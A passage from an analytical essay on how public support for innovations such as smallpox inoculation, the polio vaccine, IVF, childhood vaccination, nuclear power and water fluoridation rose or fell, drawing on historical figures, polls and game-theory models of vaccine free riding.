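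Some opponents changed their minds. William Douglass, the physician who had led the attack on Boylston, was offering inoculation to his own patients when smallpox returned in 1730. The town as a whole took longer to accept it. The table combines the figures above with figures for 1730 from When and Where in Boston's *Smallpox epidemic strikes Boston*, for the early 1750s from Benjamin Franklin's count, and for 1764 from US Deadly Events' *Smallpox Epidemic, Boston (170) & Cambridge (6), MA colony*.

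| Boston epidemic | Deaths among natural cases | Deaths among inoculated | Inoculated, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1721–22 | 844 of 5,759 (15%) | 6 of 282 (2%) | 5% |
| 1730 | nearly 500 of 3,600 (14%) | 12 of nearly 400 (3%) | about 10% |
| Early 1750s | 514 of 5,544 (9%) | 30 of 2,113 (1%) | 28% |
| 1764 | 124 of 699 (18%) | 46 of nearly 5,000 (1%) | about 88% |

Inoculation took 43 years to go from rare to normal, though its advantage was never in much doubt during that time. Public opinion was only part of the reason for the delay. Most New England towns banned inoculation except during epidemics, and many people could not afford it, according to Mass Moments, a history site. In 1764 Boston's townspeople voted to allow it, and the town made special provision for the poor for the first time.

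### The polio vaccine in 1955

On 12 April 1955, the epidemiologist Thomas Francis announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. In the part of the trial that randomly assigned children to the vaccine or a dummy injection, polio paralysed 33 of about 200,000 vaccinated children and 115 of about 200,000 others. Even without the vaccine, only about one child in 1,750 was paralysed, so it took a huge trial to show a benefit that no parent could have noticed by watching the neighbours. In 1954, before the results came out, 60% of Americans told Gallup they would like to take the vaccine and 31% said they would not.

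The harm was much easier to see. Within two weeks of the announcement, children began to fall ill after injections from Cutter Laboratories, a California company that had failed to kill the virus in some batches. The contaminated vaccine paralysed about 200 people, including some who caught the virus from vaccinated children, and killed ten. Many of the children were paralysed first in the injected arm, which left little doubt about the cause. In May the Surgeon General halted vaccination nationwide while inspectors checked every manufacturer.

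Vaccination resumed within weeks, and reported polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957. Anyone following the totals still couldn't be sure the vaccine was responsible, because cases had already halved between 1952 and 1955, before it could have had much effect. The programme probably survived because parents feared polio every summer and because officials traced the failure to one company, Cutter, which people could blame while still trusting Salk's vaccine.

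### The first birth from in vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. Before the first IVF birth, critics objected that the procedure was unnatural and that it might produce damaged babies. The birth of a healthy baby could rebut only the second objection. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought such births would be against God's will.

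Louise Brown was born in England on 25 July 1978, apparently in perfect health. The following month, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured IVF and just over a quarter opposed it. About half said they would use it themselves if they could not have children otherwise. The Harris and Gallup questions differed and were asked nine years apart, so they cannot show how much of the change was due to the birth. One healthy baby was very weak evidence of safety, by the same rule of thumb that applies to vaccinated friends.

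Objections to IVF that healthy births could not resolve have lasted longer. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 82% of Americans said IVF was morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same about destroying the spare embryos it creates.

### When other people's experience persuades

In all four cases, the results people were waiting for came quickly. Vaccine side effects appeared within days, inoculated patients recovered or died within weeks, and a pregnancy lasted nine months. The person who took the risk also stood to gain protection or a child. Someone watching could therefore ask whether taking the same risk would be worth it for them.

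Knowing someone who had gone first was important for covid-19 vaccines and probably for smallpox inoculation in a town as small as Boston. It mattered less for the polio vaccine in 1955, when most people had to rely on the trial results for evidence of the benefit, and for IVF in 1978, when people read about a single family in the newspapers. A trusted institution or heavy publicity can apparently substitute for the experience of friends. All four technologies turned out to work, so they are a poor guide to how often waiting ends in refusal.

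Finally, most people were free to wait at the start, and those who went first had usually chosen to, or their parents had chosen for them. This freedom was incomplete, since Boston's inoculated patients could infect their neighbours and some American workers later had to choose between a vaccine and a job. Waiting to see the results also depended on others being willing to go first. In December 2020, 34% of Americans wanted a covid-19 vaccine as soon as they could get one, while 39% wanted to see how it worked for others.

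## Support for vaccines after the disease has declined

The Americans who waited to see how the covid-19 vaccines worked could also see what the virus did to people. If an older vaccine has worked, parents deciding about it have probably never seen the disease. Its success can therefore reduce support for it, because parents still hear about fevers, sore arms and rumours of something worse.

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection that is most dangerous to babies. It killed about 4,400 people a year in England and Wales in the 1920s and 13 in 1974 (Prabhu, 2025, *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*). Deaths had already fallen a lot before nationwide vaccination began in 1957, so people had some reason to credit better living conditions. In 1967 an influential Swedish doctor, Justus Ström, argued that social and medical progress had made the disease milder, and he questioned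 whether children still needed the vaccine. Activists in Japan made a similar argument in the 1970s, saying that there was practically no whooping cough left. Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues (1998) describe both cases in *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control*. They conclude that as the disease became rarer, attention shifted to the illnesses that sometimes follow vaccination, many of them unrelated to it.

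### The vaccination game

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, asked how many parents would vaccinate if each cared only about the risks to their own child. They modeled the decision as a mathematical game, in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, describe the model in full.

Suppose the vaccine gives complete, lifelong protection and parents decide at birth whether to vaccinate their child. Let r be the perceived risk of vaccination divided by the perceived risk of infection. If r = 0.1, parents think the vaccine is a tenth as dangerous as catching the disease. An unvaccinated child might never catch it, so parents compare r with π, the lifetime chance that an unvaccinated child is infected, and vaccinate if π is greater than r.

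That chance depends on how contagious the disease is and on p, the proportion of children whose parents vaccinate. The usual measure of contagiousness is R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a disease circulates at a steady level, each case must lead to one new case on average. One case would lead to R0 new cases if everyone were susceptible, so the susceptible share of the population must be 1/R0. All the susceptible people are unvaccinated, and unvaccinated people make up 1 − p of the population. The share of unvaccinated people who are still susceptible is therefore 1/(R0(1 − p)). The rest have been infected, and in this model their share equals an unvaccinated child's lifetime chance of infection:

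π = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

While π is greater than r, more parents vaccinate, which lowers π. Uptake settles where the two are equal. Setting π = r and solving for p gives the self-interested level of uptake:

p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

The herd immunity threshold, above which the disease dies out, is 1 − 1/R0. As long as parents see any risk in the vaccine, p* is below this threshold. The last few parents needed to eliminate the disease would be accepting a small risk to protect children who are already fairly safe, so they free ride on other families' vaccinations. The table gives p* for a disease about as contagious as measles (R0 = 15) and for a less contagious one (R0 = 5).

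| Perceived relative risk, r | Uptake if R0 = 15 | Uptake if R0 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (herd immunity threshold) | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, free riding reduces uptake only slightly when parents judge the risks accurately. If a vaccine is a thousandth as dangerous as the disease, uptake for a disease with R0 = 15 is less than 0.01 percentage points below the herd immunity threshold. Uptake falls far below the threshold only if parents believe that the vaccine is nearly as dangerous as the disease.

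Bauch and Earn concluded that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to reduce uptake more for highly contagious diseases. The formula supports this for severe scares. If r rises from 0.1 to 1, uptake falls by 92.6 percentage points for the more contagious disease and 77.8 for the less contagious one. The formula gives the opposite result for milder scares. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, uptake falls by only 6 points for the more contagious disease and 18 for the less contagious one.

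They also found that uptake is hard to restore after a scare, even if the vaccine's perceived risk falls a long way. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a review of such models, explains that parents have less incentive to vaccinate as uptake approaches the level where it settles. With R0 = 15 and r = 0.1, an unvaccinated child's chance of infection is 67% when uptake is 80%, but only 17% when uptake is 92%.

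*Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* (Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball, 2010) simulated the first years of a new vaccine against a disease like measles, whereas the basic model describes a disease that has long circulated at a steady level. Nearly all parents in the first year's group vaccinated because the disease was still widespread. Within two to five years, uptake among self-interested parents had dropped significantly in all eight versions of the simulation. If the disease was serious, a less effective vaccine could keep uptake higher than a more effective one, because the disease remained a threat.

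### Whooping cough in Britain

A safety scare tested public support for vaccination in Britain in the 1970s. In January 1974, doctors at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London described about three dozen children with serious neurological problems, all of whom had shown signs of illness soon after a whooping cough vaccination. Newspapers and television took up the story, and parents who blamed vaccines for their children's disabilities campaigned for compensation. Prabhu reports that the share of British children getting the vaccine fell from about 80% to 30% by 1978. Later research found no evidence that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage.

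An epidemic followed between 1977 and 1979, with about 102,500 reported cases and an estimated 36 deaths. By December 1977, when there were 1,200 new cases a week, newspapers reported that the country was short of vaccine because so many parents were seeking it. A health official said that parents who had refused it were "now waking up" to their children's lack of protection. *A Disability Act?* (Millward, 2016) dates the shortage to the summer of 1978. Whichever date is right, parents reacted to the disease as the model predicts.

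The model does much worse with the actual risks. If R0 for whooping cough is about 15, uptake of 30% implies r = 0.90, so parents would have had to think the vaccine nine tenths as dangerous as the disease. An official poster from the epidemic, held by Wellcome Collection, put the risk of a serious permanent reaction at about 1 in 100,000. About 1 in 2,850 reported cases ended in death. Dividing the first risk by the second gives r of about 0.03, for which the model predicts self-interested uptake of 93%. This is a rough calculation, since many mild cases went unreported and the disease also did harm short of death. But it suggests that the scare multiplied the perceived risk many times over, and that free riding added to the effect of this mistake.

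Even before the scare, coverage of 80% would imply r = 0.67, but it is hard to believe that the average parent in 1973 thought the vaccine two thirds as dangerous as whooping cough. Many of the unvaccinated 20% had probably missed appointments or had doctors who advised against the vaccine, and the model accounts for neither.

Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, built a more realistic model in which parents copy one another and react to the current number of cases. Copying helps to explain why coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point, long after the first headlines. They fitted the model to part of the British record and tested it on the rest. With data up to 1977, the model predicted almost nothing useful. Once they added the first big peak in cases, in 1978, it predicted both coverage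 and disease fairly well for the next ten years.

This is respectable evidence that disease affects uptake, though it would be stronger if the prediction had been made before the epidemic. Bauch and Bhattacharyya also tested a rival explanation, in which fear of the vaccine rose and faded with no role for copying or disease. They tried several curves for that fear, and the most flexible one did better than the full model in three of four comparisons covering whooping cough and the later scare over the MMR vaccine and autism. They point out, however, that a curve with enough adjustable parts can fit almost anything. Nobody measured how parents' fears changed in those years, so we can't tell from the data how much of the recovery was due to the return of the disease.

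Vaccination coverage was also slow to recover. A second, larger epidemic began in England and Wales in 1981, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Coverage did not reach 92% until 1992. The danger of the first epidemic was apparently not enough on its own to bring parents back in time to prevent the second.

### How far people free ride

A laboratory game can show whether people free ride without a scare about side effects. In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) put 269 American students into groups of eight to ten for 24 rounds of an imaginary flu season. In each round, players could spend points on a vaccine that halved their risk of infection. Infection cost more points than the vaccine, and leftover points were worth up to ten dollars at the end. Everyone saw a table of how the risk fell as more of the group got vaccinated, and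 after each round they learned how many had done so.

Players were 19 percentage points less likely to buy the vaccine if all the others had bought it in the previous round than if none had. This is clear evidence of free riding, but the effect is small given the incentives. An unvaccinated player faced an 80% or 100% chance of infection if nobody was vaccinated and no risk if everyone else was, so a player who knew what the others would do should have bought the vaccine in the first case and not in the second. But players could only guess from the previous round, and the costs and risks changed every three rounds, which would have weakened their response even if they calculated carefully.

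Students who had caught the imaginary flu more often in the game were more likely to vaccinate. The number of infections among the rest of the group made no clear difference once Ibuka and colleagues accounted for how many had been vaccinated. If parents respond similarly, a few cases elsewhere in the country may do little to restore support for a vaccine.

### Doctors, habits and rules

The best evidence that complacency does not fully explain falling vaccination coverage comes from countries where coverage stayed high. Gangarosa and colleagues compared four such countries (Hungary, Poland, East Germany and the United States) with eight where opposition disrupted vaccination. Hungary had less than one reported case of whooping cough per 100,000 people for almost 30 years, so parents had little experience of the disease, yet coverage stayed near 100%. In Sweden, coverage fell from 90% in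 1974 to 12% in 1979, and in Japan it fell from nearly 80% to 10% in two years. The disease had become rare in both groups of countries, so its rarity cannot explain the difference between them.

Legal requirements explain some of the difference in whooping cough vaccination between countries. East Germany required the vaccine and reached 95% coverage, while West Germany left it voluntary and had about 11%. The United States had a scare in the 1980s after a television programme called *Vaccine Roulette*, but schools required the vaccine, and 90–95% of children had received it by the time they started school. Because the vaccine was required, the high coverage in East Germany and the United States doesn't show what parents there would have chosen freely.

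Doctors also influenced parents' decisions. Some of the most outspoken critics of the whooping cough vaccine were doctors, and in a 1977 survey in *The Times*, 47 of 97 British general practitioners said they would not recommend it unless a parent asked. The Swedish medical society abandoned the vaccine in 1979. In parts of Italy only 20% of paediatricians recommended it, although 87% of Italian mothers said they would follow their paediatrician's advice. A parent in one of those areas could leave a child unvaccinated because they trusted their doctor, not because they wanted to free ride on other people's immunity.

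Millward argues that British politics also shaped the scare. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that had caused severe birth defects, had recently made the public wary of official assurances. Expert advisers urged the government to run a publicity campaign for the vaccine, but it chose to wait for more safety research. It later agreed to pay £10,000 to each child whom vaccination had severely disabled, partly to restore confidence. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* traces the opposition to resistance to compulsory smallpox vaccination in the 19th century, when smallpox was still a familiar danger. On that account, a movement against vaccination already existed, and it gained a new opportunity when people forgot what whooping cough was like.

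Pure free riding does not easily explain measles vaccination in Italy. Measles vaccination was voluntary, and uptake averaged 56% in 1996. Vaccination against diphtheria and tetanus was compulsory, and regional coverage for those two diseases and whooping cough was 90–99%. The health service then offered the MMR vaccine free alongside the other childhood vaccines and ran a national campaign. d'Onofrio, Manfredi and Poletti (2012), in *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices in Determining the Outcome*, report that uptake reached 77% in 2003 and 90% in 2008, although vaccination remained voluntary. In a population of free riders, rising uptake would have given each remaining family less reason to vaccinate. Cost and inconvenience may explain some of the low uptake in 1996.

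Many parents probably never weigh whether to free ride on other families' vaccinations. *Beyond Rational Decision-Making* cites research in which mothers had their children vaccinated because "everyone else does", which is the reverse of free riding, since vaccination by others encourages it. Such habits can sustain vaccination for years after the disease has gone, but in a model by Oraby, Thampi and Bauch (*The influence of social norms on the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour*, 2014), a community where refusal is normal can keep refusing through frequent outbreaks. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review by Ntais and Talias (2026), accepts that free riding is real but warns against reading the models as literal descriptions of how people decide, because trust, social norms, misinformation and mandates also affect uptake.

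### American opinion since 2001

The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000, meaning that the virus no longer spread continuously within the country. A year later, Gallup found that 64% of Americans thought it "extremely important" for parents to have their children vaccinated. The share was 58% in 2019 and 40% in 2024. The share who considered it either "extremely" or "very important" also fell, from 94% in 2001 to 69% in 2024.

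The timing suggests two causes. Complacency should grow slowly, as parents who remember a disease are replaced by parents who don't, and the 6-point fall over the first 18 years fits that. The 18-point fall from 2019 to 2024 is far too fast for complacency to explain, because few people forgot measles in those five years. The second cause is probably the pandemic and the bitter political fight over covid-19 vaccines.

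Complacency should also affect both parties, since Republicans and Democrats have about equally little experience of measles. Yet in Gallup's polls, almost all of the decline came from Republicans and independents who lean Republican. Among them, the share answering "extremely important" fell from 52% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, while it stayed above 60% among Democrats and independents who lean Democratic. Support for school requirements also split by party in the Pew surveys described earlier. The recent decline therefore looks mostly partisan. Complacency may still have made it easier, because parents who had seen children die of the disease would probably be less swayed by a politician's doubts about a vaccine.

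Behaviour has changed less than opinion. According to the CDC, 92.5% of American kindergartners had received the MMR vaccine in the 2024–25 school year, compared with 95.2% in 2019–20. This small drop takes the country below the herd immunity threshold for measles, which is 93.3% if R0 is 15. Refusal is common in some places, and in 17 states more than 5% of kindergartners were exempt from at least one vaccine. In a KFF and *Washington Post* survey in the summer of 2025, about one in six parents said they had delayed or skipped a childhood vaccine other than those for flu and covid-19.

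Some state governments have moved further away from vaccine requirements than their residents have. In January 2025 West Virginia's governor ordered officials to accept religious exemptions from school vaccination, which the state had long refused, and opponents challenged the order in court. In September 2025 Texas began letting parents download its exemption form instead of requesting it by post. That same month, Florida's leaders announced a plan to end every vaccine requirement in the state, including those for schools. Health officials could drop some themselves, but ending the rest required a vote of the legislature. In the KFF survey, about eight in ten parents nationally, and a similar share in Florida, wanted schools to require measles and polio vaccines with some exemptions.

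In January 2026 the federal government reduced the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating every child against, from 17 to 11, and medical groups challenged the decision in court. States set the vaccine requirements for schools, so the decision did not directly remove any of them. But it changed the official advice parents received, and the British and Swedish cases suggest that such advice can matter a great deal.

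### When the danger returns

If support for a vaccine fades because the disease has disappeared, it should partly recover when the disease returns. *Triple contagion*, a model of competing fears of a disease and its vaccine, quotes a history of smallpox that describes this pattern in 1730s London, where people flocked to be inoculated in bad years and lost interest in good ones. In a 2018 paper, *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, the economist Emily Oster tested the idea by comparing whooping cough outbreaks in US counties with the vaccination records of children who later started kindergarten there.

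Outbreaks increased vaccination. A large outbreak reduced the share of unvaccinated children starting kindergarten by about 1.2 percentage points, more than a quarter of the usual level. Oster followed the same counties over time, so lasting differences between them, such as income or politics, are unlikely to explain the result. She also found that the response didn't match any change in future risk. Parents who considered only that risk would have had little reason to react to an outbreak that was already passing, so outbreaks probably increased vaccination by making the disease easier to imagine.

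A quarter of the unvaccinated is a substantial share, but the other three quarters stayed unvaccinated even with the disease in their own county. Some could not have the vaccine for medical reasons. Others may have refused it for reasons unrelated to the danger of the disease, like the people in earlier sections who objected to compulsion.

In 2025, a measles outbreak centred on West Texas infected more than 760 people and killed two unvaccinated children. Texas's vaccine registry recorded about 173,000 doses of measles vaccine between January and mid-March, up from about 158,000 in the same weeks of 2024. This increase of roughly 9% overstates how many people changed their minds, because officials had advised parents in affected counties to vaccinate babies early, and some of the extra doses went to children who would have had them a few months later anyway. South Carolina also reported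 higher demand for the vaccine during an outbreak that began in October 2025 and passed the Texas case total in January 2026.

These outbreaks seem to have persuaded some nearby families to vaccinate without changing the direction of national politics. Texas eased access to exemptions only months after the two deaths, and Florida announced its plan in the same year. We would expect this if fear of a disease affects personal decisions, while views on vaccine requirements depend more on party and beliefs about parental rights. Relying on outbreaks to restore support also means that children have to fall ill first.

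### Nuclear power and the energy crisis

People easily overlook reliable electricity, just as they overlook a disease that nobody catches. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut gas supplies to Europe, fuel prices rose sharply around the world, giving people reason to think about where their power came from. In Japan, where the 2011 Fukushima accident had turned most people against nuclear power, the *Asahi* newspaper found in February 2022 that 38% favoured restarting idle reactors and 47% were opposed. A year later, 51% favoured restarts and 42% were opposed, the first majority in favour since the accident.

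Doing without the reactors had become more expensive that year, although there was no new evidence of their benefits and most of Japan's were still shut down. Under the threshold rule, perceived benefit rose because the alternative got worse, much as whooping cough raised the perceived benefit of a vaccine that had not changed. France fits this pattern too, since its government continued with plans for new reactors in 2022 even though faults had shut down many of the existing ones.

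The rise in American support for nuclear power is harder to attribute to the crisis. Gallup found that 44% of Americans favoured nuclear power in 2016, when oil and gas were cheap, 51% in March 2022 and 55% a year later. Support kept rising as the crisis eased, reaching 61% in 2025. Climate concerns and growing demand for electricity may have contributed. Support had been 62% in 2010, so some of the rise was a recovery.

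In Germany, opinion changed too late to affect the decision. The government had planned to close the last three reactors at the end of 2022 but kept them running for a few extra months because of the crisis. When they shut in April 2023, 59% of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD said closing them was wrong.

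## Fluoridation: a benefit few people can see, decided by vote

American researchers measured what fluoridation does for teeth in whole cities over many years. During those years, American voters rejected it more often than they approved it.

In the early 20th century, dentists in Colorado noticed that people with brown-stained teeth had unusually little decay. In 1931 a chemist traced such stains to high levels of natural fluoride in drinking water. *The Story of Fluoridation*, a history from the US government's dental research institute (NIDCR), reports that H. Trendley Dean, a government scientist, then found that up to one part per million of fluoride caused no stains in most people and only mild ones in a few. He wanted to know whether adding that much to a city's water would prevent decay.

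### The Grand Rapids trial

Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its water on 25 January 1945. Muskegon, a nearby city that also drew its water from Lake Michigan, added none and served as the control. Lennon's *One in a million* reports that dentists first examined 28,614 children aged 4 to 16 in Grand Rapids and 7,786 in Muskegon. They then examined samples of schoolchildren every year and analysed the results for those who had lived in the same city more or less continuously.

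Arnold, Dean and Knutson reported the results after six and a half years in *Effect of Fluoridated Public Water Supplies On Dental Caries Prevalence*. The table gives the average number of decayed, missing or filled permanent teeth per child.

| Age | Grand Rapids, 1944–45 | Grand Rapids, 1951 | Change | Muskegon, 1944–45 | Muskegon, 1951 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −67% | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1% |
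| 9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | −48% | 3.8 | 3.5 | −8% |
| 12 | 8.1 | 5.9 | −27% | 8.7 | 7.7 | −11% |
| 16 | 13.5 | 11.1 | −18% | 14.1 | 13.2 | −6% |

The youngest children benefited most, as we'd expect if fluoride was the cause, since only they had drunk the water all their lives. Decay also fell a little in Muskegon, so some of the improvement in Grand Rapids would probably have happened anyway. If we subtract Muskegon's fall, fluoridation spared the average nine-year-old about 1.6 bad teeth.

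The trial compared only two cities and did not assign fluoride at random, and the dentists knew which city they were in. It also lost its control group early, in July 1951, when officials in Muskegon decided they had seen enough evidence and fluoridated their own water. The better-known later results therefore compare children in Grand Rapids with children of the same age there before the trial. After 15 years, those aged 12 to 14 had 50–63% less decay. About one in ten of the older children had some mottling of the enamel, nearly all of it very faint.

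Muskegon's officials saw a benefit in the next city and acted on it, but after a similar trial in New York State, Kingston rejected fluoridation. Newburgh added fluoride from 1945, with Kingston as the control, and after ten years Newburgh's children had about 60% less decay. *Kingston, NY Helped Prove Fluoride Works. So Why Don't We Use It?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2025), an article in favour of fluoridation, describes how Kingston turned it down for the next seven decades. In 1962 opponents filed a petition with 300 signatures that called fluoridation a communist scheme. The council then insisted on a city-wide referendum before any change, and a week later the water board ruled against fluoridation. In 1970 Newburgh's mayor wrote that fluoridation was one of the best health programmes his city had ever had, but Kingston's council rejected it again the following year. When New York's governor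 proposed to require it in 1975, the local assemblyman, Maurice Hinchey, said the issue was "freedom of choice", not health.

### How the votes went

Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, who reviewed the research for the CDC, collected the results of American referendums on fluoridation in several periods:

| Period | Referendums | Voters approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–67 | 1,009 | 41% |
| 1980–88 | 150 | 36% |
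| 1989–94 | 32 | 59% |
| 2000 | 23 | 39% |

Voters did not become more supportive of fluoridation as the evidence for it accumulated in the 1950s. On 8 November 1960, 16 of the 22 communities that voted on it rejected it, according to *Fluoridation*, a study for the US Congress (Quimby and Bennett, 1972).

Officials were much more favourable than voters. From 1980 to 1988 they approved fluoridation in about three quarters of their decisions, and in 2000 councils and boards approved it in ten of eleven votes. Fluoridation spread mainly through such decisions. *Status of Controlled Fluoridation in the United States, 1945-57* lists 1,631 communities that were adding fluoride at the end of 1957. A council or similar body had authorised it in 82% of them, and voters in only 5%. By 2002, 171 million Americans had fluoridated water. Public acceptance therefore looks much higher when judged by use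 than when judged by referendums.

Comparing the two routes exaggerates the effect of asking voters. Councils often called a referendum because a proposal had become controversial, so the towns that voted were probably already more hostile. Comparing states by their rules is slightly fairer, since a town does not choose its state's rules. Quimby and Bennett named four states that required a referendum for every fluoridation decision (Maine, Massachusetts, Nebraska and New Hampshire) and reported that few residents of those states had fluoridated water. But those states may have differed from the others in other ways.

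The most thorough study of the question, *The Politics of Community Conflict* (Crain, Katz and Rosenthal, 1969), examined how more than 700 cities had dealt with fluoridation. According to the summary of its findings in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (Martin, 1989), cities were most likely to adopt fluoridation if their form of government gave residents little say, for instance where parties controlled local elections. Cities with non-partisan elections, which made it easier for residents to take part, were more likely to hold a referendum and so more likely to reject fluoridation.

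Crain and his colleagues also found that the best-educated communities had the most trouble with fluoridation, even though surveys of individuals had found more support among educated people. Their explanation was that middle-class residents are easier to mobilise and their politicians more cautious, so proposals there more often turn into public fights. If that is right, a city could have more supporters than its neighbour and still be less likely to adopt fluoridation. Other differences between the cities could also have affected the results, but most cities had settled on a form of government before anyone proposed fluoridation, so the dispute is unlikely to have determined which form they chose.

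Voters can overturn fluoridation even when a council approves it unanimously. Portland, Oregon, had voted fluoridation down three times since 1956 before its council approved it 5–0 in September 2012, according to High Country News' *Don't drink the water*. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in May 2013 about 61% of voters rejected the plan. Opponents can stop a new fluoridation scheme by winning at any one of the stages where it can be blocked.

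### Why a measured success lost

The benefit in Grand Rapids was large by public health standards, but parents would have had trouble seeing it. The average 12-year-old there had six bad teeth in 1951 instead of eight. A parent whose child had six bad teeth would have been unlikely to conclude that fluoridation was helping, and no dentist could identify the two teeth it had saved.

People found it much easier to blame fluoride for harm than to credit it with preventing cavities. In early January 1945, weeks before Grand Rapids added any fluoride to its water, residents complained that it was causing weight gain and rashes. In another community, complaints about symptoms stopped the programme before the engineers had started it. Anyone can connect a rash to a change in the water, but it takes a survey of thousands of people to show that fluoride prevents cavities.

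Fluoridation also exposes everyone on a water supply, so people who doubt it cannot hold off until they see how others fare, and can avoid it only by buying bottled water or a filter. Their only other way to act on their doubts is through politics, which makes opponents of fluoridation more active than one would expect from their numbers.

Referendum campaigns give opponents of fluoridation a chance to win over voters. Polls taken before a campaign often found large majorities in favour, but fluoridation then lost the vote. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky argued in the 1960s that voters were confused because they heard people with impressive titles contradict each other and could not tell whose authority counted for more, so they chose what looked like the safe option. News coverage may have added to the confusion. *Fluoridation advocacy in referenda where media coverage is balanced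 yet biased* (2018) examined 234 articles on 11 referendums in three US cities. As its title suggests, giving both sides similar treatment can mislead readers when nearly all the experts are on one side.

Voting no in this situation can be reasonable. Suppose a voter believes that fluoride will save their child two fillings, and regards a serious illness as 500 times as bad as a filling. A 0.4% chance that fluoride causes the illness is enough to cancel the benefit (0.004 × 500 = 2 fillings). Opponents can therefore win this voter over by raising a slight doubt about safety, without convincing them that fluoride is dangerous.

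Confusion does not explain why opponents raised enough doubt to win in some towns but not in others. Chadwick and colleagues describe an alternative explanation, in which the outcome depends on local leaders. In their account, mayors, newspapers and civic groups back the proposal at first but fall silent when the argument turns nasty, and voters take their silence as a sign that something is wrong with the proposal. Studies found that fluoridation campaigns succeeded more often when mayors and newspapers supported them, although leaders may also prefer to support proposals that look likely to win.

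Neither account gives much weight to what opponents said they cared about. Martin complained that sociologists had treated opposition as something to explain away because they assumed fluoridation was right. Quimby and Bennett thought it was safe and effective, and called the medical argument "no contest". Yet the real dispute, they concluded, was about religious freedom, individual rights and who should decide about a person's health, and a better dental trial could not have settled that.

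If voters simply prefer the option that looks safe, they should also be reluctant to give up fluoride after having it for years. The record partly supports this. By 1965, when thousands of American communities had adopted fluoridation, 143 had stopped at some point and 32 had started again. Commissioners in Pinellas County, Florida, ended fluoridation in 2011. At the next election, voters voted out two who had supported the decision, and the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Battles over water fluoridation spread across the country* connects their defeat to the fluoride issue. Voters in Brigham City, Utah, kept a programme that dated from 1965 after dentists campaigned for it, according to ADA News' *Utah city defeats ballot measure to remove fluoride from drinking water*. But San Diego's voters ended an existing programme in 1954, by 53% to 47%, according to Voice of San Diego.

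### What happened when cities stopped

Removing fluoride could make its benefit easier to see. The clearest early case is Antigo, Wisconsin, where residents voted to restore fluoridation after surveys found a sharp rise in children's tooth decay over three years without it. The weak form of the claim predicts this kind of change of mind, although voters still needed the surveys to learn about the rise.

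Calgary, in the Canadian province of Alberta, provides a more recent and better-documented test. Its council voted 10–3 to end fluoridation in 2011, when the equipment needed an expensive upgrade and some councillors objected to medicating people without their consent. Edmonton, the province's other big city, kept fluoridating. Researchers led by Lindsay McLaren of the University of Calgary compared seven-year-olds in the two cities. In 2018–19, 64.8% of the children in Calgary had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55.1% in Edmonton. Each city's sample included about 2,600 children, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

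The end of fluoridation may not explain the whole difference between Calgary and Edmonton. *Comments on recent community water fluoridation studies* notes that Calgary's children had started with less decay than Edmonton's, which makes the later gap more striking. But decay in Calgary was already rising by 2010, before fluoridation stopped, and then rose faster. Critics accused the researchers of leaving the 2009–10 survey out of one of their papers. McLaren, Patterson and colleagues (2017), in *Fluoridation cessation*, replied that the paper was about decay on individual tooth surfaces, which that survey had not recorded, and that they had prepared other papers on other aspects of the data. This is a fair defense of their conduct, but something other than the end of fluoridation was already increasing decay in Calgary before 2011 and may have continued to afterward.

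The results for permanent teeth were less clear, perhaps because seven-year-olds have not had theirs for long. *Fluoridation cessation and oral health equity* also found more decay among poorer children in both cities, so fluoridated water had not removed that inequality in Edmonton. Juneau, Alaska, which stopped fluoridating in 2007, had a similar result to Calgary's. *Consequences of community water fluoridation cessation for Medicaid-eligible children and adolescents* (Meyer, Margaritis and Mendelsohn, 2018) compared dental claims there from 2003 and 2012 for children on public health insurance and found more treatment for decay in the later year. The study had no comparison city, so other changes over those nine years could have contributed.

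Even if fluoride accounts for the whole gap between Calgary and Edmonton, hardly any parent could have noticed the benefit. About 45% of Edmonton's seven-year-olds had no decay in their baby teeth and, judging by Calgary's figures, about 35% would have had none without fluoride. So nearly four in five of Edmonton's decay-free children would have had no decay anyway (35 ÷ 45 = 0.78), and nobody can tell which ones they are.

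In October 2021, 62% of Calgary's voters favoured bringing fluoride back. Most of them had probably never been opposed, so the result does not prove that the evidence changed their minds. About 53% of voters had supported fluoridation in 1989 and about 55% in 1998, and the council, not the voters, ended it. Support rose by about seven percentage points between 1998 and 2021, but many of the voters were different people by then, and doctors and dentists had campaigned hard for a "yes".

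The research probably had more influence on the council, which had a reason to reopen the question once decay had risen. After the referendum, the council voted 13–2 to restore fluoridation. Calgary then had to rebuild its equipment, and fluoridation resumed only in June 2025, when a child born at the time the city stopped would have been about 14.

### A smaller benefit and a new question about risk

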